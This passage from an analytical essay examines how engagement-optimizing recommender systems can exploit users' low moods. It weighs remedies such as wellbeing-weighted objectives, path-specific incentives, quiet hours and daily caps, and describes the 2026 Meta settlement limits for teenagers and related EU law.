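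Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users based on a million real film ratings. It raised long-run engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A much simpler rule, which suggests a break whenever use passes a threshold, raised it by 5.74% with the best threshold, but a slightly lower threshold reduced it. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that long-term engagement and wellbeing are closely connected, but their objective includes only engagement. Users who would come back just as often without breaks get none, however tired they are. A legally required pause covers these users too, because it applies whether or not it increases use.

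*Recommendation and Temptation* takes account of what the user would do if she ignored the recommendation. People in its model choose by a mixture of enrichment (how much good an item does them) and temptation (how appealing it is). The system recommends whatever gives the highest expected enrichment:

chance she picks it × its enrichment + chance she doesn't × enrichment of what she does instead

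The best choice can change completely with the alternative. In this invented example, the chances stay the same in both cases to keep it simple:

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance she picks it | If she would otherwise gamble (0) | If she would otherwise study (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Funny clip | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
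| Nothing | | | 0 | 7 |

The popular science show is the best recommendation for the gambler because it is tempting enough to compete, but it is best to recommend nothing to the student.

This method beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in every simulation the paper reports, including one built on real film ratings with simulated clicks. When the alternatives were, on average, less enriching and more tempting than what the platform offered, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings, because it kept people away from those alternatives. Whether an engagement optimizer harms someone therefore depends partly on what it displaces. The method's weakness is that the platform has to know how good the alternatives are. The paper suggests brief surveys, but a survey average wouldn't reflect that a particular user has an exam tomorrow. The model also adds up enrichment one choice at a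 time, so it wouldn't count the harm from a clip that spoils the next day.

### Acting on inferred distress

Some researchers infer users' mood from their behaviour and include it in the reward. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ESMR that normally ranks videos by predicted engagement. After three consecutive days of negative or neutral mood, it switches to reinforcement learning, with a bonus each time the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one.

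In a 30-day simulation with 1,000 users, ESMR cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 to 2.14 compared with ranking by engagement alone. Engagement fell by only 2.25%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the emotional reward caused this. When Jain and colleagues switched it off, negative days per user rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery was slightly faster, taking 7.74 days instead of 7.82. The paper doesn't explain why users had about 15 negative days in this test but two in the main result.

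The bigger problem is how the system defines mood. Jain and colleagues grouped simulated days by behaviour and gave each group an emotion. "Happy" meant high interaction and steady viewing, "stressed" meant a lot of scrolling with little watching, and "disappointed" meant low engagement. Their classifier predicted these labels with 98.3% accuracy, but it used much the same behaviour that had defined them, so the figure is not evidence that it can detect how anyone feels. If a company used these definitions, the wellbeing term would become a second engagement term, because the system could earn the happiness bonus by getting a stressed user to watch more videos to the end.

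Better sensing would fix that problem but create another. A system that can recognize a third bad day in a row can offer comfort, but an ad or notification system could use the same output to target someone when they are easiest to reach. Changing the sign of the reward is enough to turn the helpful system into the harmful one. A company that builds such a detector should keep the output away from ads and notifications, delete the output quickly, and log every system that reads it.

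Language models make the sensing more powerful. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents its method partly as a response to the inversion problem. The method collects observations of what someone does on her computer over several days, and a language model infers her motives. It might conclude, for example, that she takes on too many commitments because she finds it hard to say no. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated its conclusions as deeper than those of an earlier method (1.17 compared with −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 compared with 1.72). In a trial with 12 people, an assistant guided by these conclusions was better at meeting their underlying needs, but this required observing each person's computer use for at least four days. A designer who wants a system to understand what users really want has to decide whether users would accept that much observation.

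### Removing the incentive to change her

A designer can try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing users' moods, instead of rewarding it for good moods. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. The paper's method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. The system can still respond to changes in the delicate part, but it gets no credit for causing them.

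They illustrate this with a robot hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long one 1, but a person is standing on the short path. A robot running an ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person falls in by accident, in which case it takes the short one.

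In the two-mood example, a system trained this way would get no credit for the extra scrolling that follows a low mood, so it would choose exactly as the short-horizon ranker does. The user would be low on a third of days instead of two-thirds, and the learning claim would be false of the system. But it would still exploit every low mood it didn't cause. To make it help her, the objective would need a positive weight on wellbeing.

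Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' tastes as delicate. Tastes drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm. Moods may not meet that condition, since in the two-mood example a ranker that couldn't detect mood kept the user low without any incentive to do so.

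The reward is also hard to estimate. Experiments can measure only effects one step ahead. Beyond that, the same person would have to watch one clip and have the mood that follows from another, so designers have to rely on simulation or assumptions.

Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty under which the system is rewarded for engagement and also for recommending content that users would have valued with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Someone has to choose these reference points, and Carroll and colleagues point out that relying only on a user's original tastes would lead the system to keep those tastes from changing.

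A real company would also have to estimate tastes from logs. When Carroll and colleagues did this, they estimated the unpenalized system's total on these three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Their estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, so the method looks more useful for choosing between systems than for certifying that one is safe.

Most people would refuse to say which tastes a system should give them, but nearly everyone would rather feel well than badly. A penalty on any change in mood would discourage the system from cheering people up. It makes more sense to penalize the system only when a user's mood falls below what a neutral feed, such as a chronological one, would have produced.

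### Disputes over what to count

A welfare integral based on momentary ratings treats adaptation as recovery. Suppose a woman sees less of her friends because of an app, her mood falls by a point, and the drop then halves every four weeks as she gets used to it. The total loss is less than 6 point-weeks. If she never adapted, it would be 52 point-weeks in the first year. On one view the smaller figure is right, because she really does feel better. On another, she has still lost her friends and has merely stopped expecting company. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. Ratings alone can't settle it, so a designer should also track measures that don't improve just because people get used to a loss, such as hours of sleep and time spent with friends. The company shouldn't report a recovery if only mood has improved.

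The opposite worry is that an objective that counts only feeling would demote sad or difficult content that users value. A film about a war or a friend's post about a death may lower someone's mood for an evening, and she may still be very glad she saw it. ESMR goes further and treats three neutral days as a reason to step in, although many people can feel neutral for three days and be perfectly well. One remedy is to apply the wellbeing term only to content that the ranker picked, and to exempt anything the user searched for or that came from a friend. Another is to ask her the next day whether the time was well spent, and to disregard the drop in mood if she answers with a strong yes. The second remedy takes more work, but it also protects valuable content that the ranker picked, such as a good documentary by a stranger.

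These cases are part of a wider dispute between felt happiness and considered preference. Kleinberg and colleagues side with considered preference, treating what the deliberate "system 2" wants as what the person actually wants. The welfare integral counts every pleasant moment, including those that only system 1 enjoys. Suppose someone promises herself she will stop watching comedy at eleven, then happily watches until two in the morning. The extra hours raise the integral for that evening, even though she had planned to stop. Counting the next day narrows the gap between the two approaches, because tiredness lowers the integral, but they still conflict if she feels fine. *Recommendation and Temptation* leaves the choice open by letting "enrichment" stand for whatever users genuinely want to maximize. A company that trains a system has to choose between the approaches and should disclose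 its choice.

Someone also has to set the weight, and small differences can have large effects. In the two-mood example, raising w from 20 to 22 cuts the user's low days from a third to an eighth and reduces her minutes by 22%. A company that sets the weight itself has good reason to stop at 20. Users could set their own, but the same user might raise it at noon and lower it at midnight, so any reduction should take effect only the next day. Regulators could set it, though they would struggle to defend any particular number of minutes per unit of mood.

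A cap on low days may be easier to debate than a weight, because people can discuss whether a fifth is too many without discussing an exchange rate. If the company had to keep low days to at most a fifth, its best option would be to show restorative content on every good day and on 40% of low days, for an average of 34.4 minutes. In *System 2 Recommenders*, Kording (2025) proposes that universities build recommenders for long-term goals, arguing that they can put human flourishing first in ways commercial platforms can't. That would change who sets the weight, but a university would still have to persuade people to use its feed.

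The last objection is that steering someone's mood without telling her is paternalistic, even if it makes her feel better. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the risk of unintended emotional manipulation and call for consent, transparency and user controls. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that behavioural economics should aim for algorithms that improve decisions "while preserving agency". The usual reply is correct that every ranking influences people, so a company can't avoid the issue by ignoring wellbeing, but this doesn't justify every kind of influence. A company can stop profiting from low moods without permission, but it should ask users before it tries to change their moods, and they should be able to see that the feature is on and switch it off.

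### How the objective can fail

Even a well-chosen objective can fail once a system optimizes it. The system can learn to raise the survey score without making anyone feel better, for instance by ending sessions with something pleasant. If the reward uses predicted answers, the system can also learn to produce whatever behaviour the predictor associates with happy users, as ESMR could. To check for this, the company should compare the trained measure with one that is never used in training, such as experience sampling run by an outside team. Suppose the predicted score rises by 0.3 standard deviations in a randomized trial with 6,300 people in each group. If the independent ratings barely change, most of that rise is an artefact, since a trial of that size would probably detect a change as small as 0.05 standard deviations.

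Flattened mood is harder to spot because it can look like success. Jain and colleagues count a 37.8% fall in mood volatility among their good results. But a person whose ratings go from 3, 5, 8 and 8 to 6, 6, 6 and 6 has the same average and no volatility, and she has lost her two best days as well as her worst. The risk is greatest when the objective rewards stability or penalizes low moods more than it rewards high ones. To check for flattening, the company can record the cutoffs for the top and bottom quarters of each person's ratings before launch. If fewer of her ratings fall below the lower cutoff after launch and just as many reach the upper one, the system has helped. If both very low and very high ratings have become rarer, it has flattened her mood.

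The average can also improve because the unhappiest users leave, and the scale can reward the system for driving them away. When low days score −1, anyone who is low more than half the time has a negative total, so a system that stops counting people once they quit gains when that person leaves. Making every score positive removes that incentive, but then the system gains by keeping everyone, including people who would be happier without the app.

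The company can check its wellbeing figure by fixing the list of users at the start and continuing to measure all of them, whether or not they stay. Suppose 800 users average +0.5 and 200 average −0.4, for an overall average of +0.32. If the 200 leave, the average for current users rises to +0.5. If a follow-up survey shows that the leavers now average −0.5, the average for all 1,000 has fallen to +0.3. If it shows that they have risen to +0.2, the average for all 1,000 is +0.44, and the company has learned that those who left were better off without its product.

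## Limiting when and how often a system may reach people

An objective that counts wellbeing is limited by how accurately it measures mood. A company or regulator can also restrict when and how often a system reaches people, which requires little more than tracking the time and counting contacts. These limits apply whether or not anyone can prove that the system has learned to exploit low moods.

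### Limits that need no measure of mood

Quiet hours stop a system from sending messages, or close the app, for a set period. In the opening example, quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. would have prevented the system from moving the woman's alert to 12:40 a.m., regardless of what it learned from her logs. The system could still learn to send alerts at 9:55 p.m., or send all the night's delayed alerts at 7 a.m. A good rule therefore also limits how many delayed alerts arrive when quiet hours end.

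A daily cap limits total use. It can also change what an optimizer gains from a user's mood, because most of that gain comes from very long sessions on low days. Adding a cap to the two-mood example gives these average minutes a day:

| Daily cap | Always absorbing | Restorative when good, absorbing when low | Always restorative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 40 | 31.25 |
| 50 minutes | 41.7 | 36.7 | 31.25 |
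| 35 minutes | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| 30 minutes | 28.3 | 30 | 30 |

With a cap just below 35 minutes, the long-horizon optimizer no longer gains by lowering the user's mood on good days. A cap of 50 minutes reduces her use but leaves that incentive in place. No cap, whatever its length, creates an incentive to help her out of a low mood, because restorative content on low days at best ties with the alternative.

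The right cap depends on the user. A two-hour cap would never affect this woman, who watches for an hour at most. For someone who watched four times as long in every state, the threshold would be 140 minutes, so a two-hour cap would be low enough.

Pauses during a session give the user a chance to stop. They can backfire, as the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform did. Because breaks can make pleasant experiences more enjoyable, a pause might also refresh someone's interest in the feed. Showing a plain screen during the pause is safer than showing an entertaining clip.

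A cap on repeated exposure limits how many posts of one kind a user sees in a period. It requires a classifier for the posts but no information about her mood. Its strength depends on how many of the relevant posts the classifier recognizes:

posts shown before the cap takes effect ≈ cap ÷ share recognized

If a system caps sensitive posts at four a day and its classifier recognizes half of them, a user sees about eight. Meta's screening tools recognized only 1.5% of the sensitive content in its study of teenagers. At that rate, the user could see about 267 sensitive posts before the cap took effect.

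### How Meta came to accept limits

The most detailed limits on a large platform come from a settlement that Meta reached with American states after it lost twice in court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for $6 million over an "addictive" design that contributed to a 20-year-old's declining mental health, according to the news site Stocktonia. Schrager reports in *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* that Snap and TikTok had settled before that trial.

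The same month, New Mexico won the first jury verdict in the country against Meta over child safety. A judge there ordered Meta to pay $942 million in penalties and to limit minors to 90 hours of use a month. Meta said it would appeal.

A larger group of states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, alleging that it designed features that led to compulsive use and that it misled the public about the risks. The trial opened on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement the following week. On 26 August the judge entered a consent judgment, a court order that makes the agreed terms enforceable.

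Meta denies the allegations and any liability. The judgment doesn't end lawsuits by individuals or school districts, and Schrager reports that the next federal trial in that group is due in February 2027.

### What the consent judgment requires

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the main limits apply by default to users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states and territories.

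| Limit | Default | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging and settings |
| Night notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Urgent security and integrity notices |
| School notifications | Off from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, 15 August to 15 June | Messages, security and integrity notices |
| Daily cap | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes |
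| Notice | After 15 minutes of continuous use | |
| Pauses | At 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | |

Meta has until late December 2026 to add the notice and the pauses. The six-month period for product changes ends in late February 2027, so nobody can yet measure the judgment's full effect.

Some details close obvious loopholes. The daily count resets at midnight, when the night block begins, so a teenager can't use two hours before midnight and two more straight after. Time on several accounts counts towards one total. When the two hours run out, Meta may not suggest that the teenager switch to messaging, a long video or its other app. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), only a parent can lift the daily cap or the night block. A parent who loosens the cap must first choose whether the change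 lasts a day, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back.

Other gaps remain. From 10 p.m. to midnight the app sends no notifications, but users can still open it, and a teenager who has used up her two hours can still watch 25-minute videos.

The limits also depend on identifying teenagers correctly. Within a year, methods that Meta licenses from other companies must misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Meta's own methods may misclassify up to 7% and 14% of these groups at first, but no more than 5% and 10% within two years. Even when these final targets are met, up to one in ten older teenagers could escape the limits without trying. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it must treat the person as a teenager.

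The agreement requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they follow or have befriended, and to repeat the offer every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. Meta may not preselect either answer, and a parent can make this feed the default. Meta must also interrupt repeated exposure to what the agreement calls "Sensitive Aggregate Content". As the name implies, this limit covers the accumulation of posts, which a filter that judges each post separately would miss.

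Neither term changes what the personalized feed maximizes. A teenager who declines the chronological feed still gets a personalized one that Meta can train on minutes watched. Katharina Kopp objects in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that holding young people's attention is "the business model working as intended".

The limits also don't apply to adults' feeds, so they would not protect the woman in the opening example. If she were 17, they would stop the alert at 12:40 a.m. and the scrolling at 1:30. But at 11 p.m. the ranker could still show her the clips that keep her watching longest when she feels low.

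An independent auditor will report on Meta's compliance every year for five years. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the auditor can obtain raw data, internal documents and communications relevant to the terms. Meta must also supply data on how the pauses perform, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. The separate figures are useful because an average over all teenagers would include many who never reach a pause.

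In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says the settlement doesn't go as far as what his state had already won. But the settlement's default time limit is stricter, at two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, compared with New Mexico's 90. A monthly limit also does less to prevent a night of heavy use, because a teenager could spend ten hours on the app one Saturday and still have 80 left.

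### The terms that depend on rivals

Some of Meta's terms tighten if Snap, TikTok, YouTube and any new competitor with enough teenage users all accept equivalent limits. Those limits can come from an agreement, a law or a voluntary commitment certified by an auditor. Meta's daily cap would fall to one hour per app, with the two-hour total still in place, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Both commitments would last ten years instead of five.

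About 30% of the money also depends on rivals accepting the limits and, if their annual profits exceed $10 billion, taking on payments comparable to Meta's conditional share. This is probably why Meta (2026) names only YouTube and TikTok when it describes the conditions.

If the rivals refuse, Meta keeps about $5 billion and can let its daily cap and night block lapse after five years. If they join, Meta pays more but has less reason to fear losing teenagers to them, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*. He adds that rivals may prefer joining to being sued. He also lists criticisms of the deal, including that some of its changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. A legislature might therefore be unable to copy all of the settlement's terms.

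Reports of the total differ because they count different payments.

| Reported total | What it counts | Guaranteed part |
|---|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | Ten annual instalments to 51 jurisdictions | $11.7 billion |
| $17.1 billion | The instalments plus $459 million for separate claims over Cambridge Analytica | $12.1 billion |
| $17.2 billion | Both of these plus $75 million for the states' costs | $12.2 billion |
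| $18 billion | The instalments plus up to $1.335 billion for Texas | $12.7 billion |

The agreement's exhibits support the first three rows. Meta has not published a breakdown of its $18 billion figure, but adding the separate Texas deal to the instalments reproduces both parts of it, $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

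### What European law covers

European law addresses the exploitation of vulnerable people more directly, but it mostly does not cover passing moods. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system could therefore break the rule even if nobody at the company intended the result.

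Feeling low at one in the morning does not count as an age, a disability or a social or economic situation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines support this reading. They accept that temporary unemployment can count as an economic situation but exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Someone with long-term depression might be able to rely on disability, and a 15-year-old could rely on age.

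The Act separately bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whether or not they exploit a particular vulnerability. It is less clear that a ranker uses such a technique when it only sorts posts by the time users are expected to spend.

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The ban would cover a beauty ad aimed at a girl because she had just deleted a selfie. It wouldn't cover the Monday-morning campaign that PHD recommended if every viewer got the same ad, and it doesn't stop a feed from using the girl's history to choose posts.

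For feeds, the Act relies on a broader duty that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to mental wellbeing, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached this duty through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalized recommender. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and suggested effective breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings.

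PPC Land reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings about addictive design at Meta on 10 July 2026. Preliminary findings don't establish a breach, and the company can respond to them. Still, the TikTok case goes further than the American settlement in one respect, because the Commission treats the recommender itself as part of the problem.

A third law, the Digital Fairness Act, may close some of the gap around mood. It would update consumer law, and the Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. In a 2024 review that led to the plan, the Commission criticized advertising that exploits "negative mental states". The proposal would not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on a text.

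### Whether pauses and limits work

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the settlement's 15-minute notice. For a week, 104 people used an Android app that detected infinite scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. Once a session passed 15 minutes, the app randomly triggered one of three interventions. The first was a pop-up suggesting a break. The second made the content gradually harder to see over three and a half minutes, and the third made the phone vibrate more and more over the same period.

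The pop-up got people to stop soonest. But people who didn't act on it immediately soon rated it much worse, while ratings of the visual version held steady as it grew stronger. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, perhaps because they needed a clear signal. The type of intervention made little difference for people with low impulsivity.

Context, including mood and stress, had little influence on which intervention worked, which gives some support to limits that ignore mood. However, an earlier study by Meinhardt's group found that people in a low mood at home stopped scrolling sooner after an intervention, while sleepy people were more likely to accept the suggestion but less likely to act on it. If that holds for teenagers, a pause will be least effective late at night, which favours a block at those hours.

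Meinhardt and colleagues compared interventions with each other, not with uninterrupted sessions. They measured how soon people stopped, which doesn't show whether they opened the app again ten minutes later or felt better the next day. A week is also too short to show whether people learn to dismiss a notice they see several times a day.

The evidence for limits that people set for themselves covers a longer period. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the limit-setting tool reduced use over twelve weeks. The researchers measured combined use of the tracked platforms, so switching between them can't explain the reduction, but people may have moved to TikTok, which the study didn't track. The participants were adults who could choose their own limits, whereas a teenager with a compulsory cap may want to get round it.

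*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier tools and concludes that stricter enforcement generally cuts screen time more but can frustrate people into abandoning the tool. Teenagers need a parent to switch off Meta's cap, but they can still go to another app.

Lukoff and colleagues also surveyed 606 YouTube users about what they wanted to change. About a third of the goals were about how much they watched. About half were about what they watched, such as fewer comedy clips and more educational videos, and a time cap does not help with those.

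In the experiment that followed, 46 people each spent a week with three versions of a YouTube app. One opened with recommendations, another with a search box, and the third let them switch between the two. The switchable version gave them a greater sense of control and satisfaction, and helped them use YouTube in line with their goals. The result supports offering a choice of feeds, as the settlement does, but most participants already wanted to change their habits, and many teenagers may dismiss the offer every 90 days.

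### Telling an improvement from a move to another app

Meta argues that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". The company has an interest in saying so, since it wants its rivals to accept the same limits, but the deactivation experiments provide some support for the claim. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps.

Meta's own logs can't settle the question because they don't show what happens on TikTok. Suppose researchers compare teenagers who have the limits with similar teenagers who don't. The two sets of results below are invented, and each figure is the daily difference between the groups:

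| Measure | If the limits helped | If use only moved |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | −40 minutes | −40 minutes |
| Other social and video apps | +10 minutes | +38 minutes |
| All phone use after midnight | −20 minutes | −1 minute |
| Sleep | +15 minutes | 0 |
| Next-day mood | +0.06 SD | 0 |

A company that checked only its own apps would report the same success in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers need hourly records of every app used on the phone, a measure of sleep, and mood ratings that continue into the next day. Total screen time isn't enough. A teenager who replaces an hour of bleak clips with an hour of talking to a friend may be better off even though her screen time hasn't changed. Another may spend less time on her phone but be worse off because she has lost her only late-night company.

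Random assignment would give the clearest answer. Meta could phase in the limits before each deadline and choose at random which teenagers get them first, although a few weeks would be too short to measure slow effects. The study should concentrate on people the limits affect. If a quarter of teenagers use the apps after midnight and the night block improves their mood by 0.06 standard deviations, the average improvement among all teenagers is 0.015. Detecting that would take about 70,000 people in each group. Recruiting only teenagers who already used the apps after midnight would reduce the number to about 4,400.

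The settlement provides some of the means for such research. Meta has agreed to share consenting users' data with a new independent foundation that will study teenagers' wellbeing. These users may differ from those who don't consent, and the foundation would still need records from other apps. According to Ortutay and Chan, the auditor will assess both how Meta implements the safety features and how well they work. Unless that assessment includes mood and sleep, a pause could count as effective because a teenager closed Instagram, even if she then opened TikTok.

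Outside researchers can also use the age cutoff to test whether the limits help. When users turn 18, the default cap and night block no longer apply to them. Researchers could record users' phone use, sleep and mood for a month before and a month after their eighteenth birthdays. Turning 18 can change a person's life in other ways, so they would need the same records from people who turned 18 before the limits began. If late-night use jumps at 18 only in the group that had the limits, and sleep and mood worsen with it, the limits had probably been helping.
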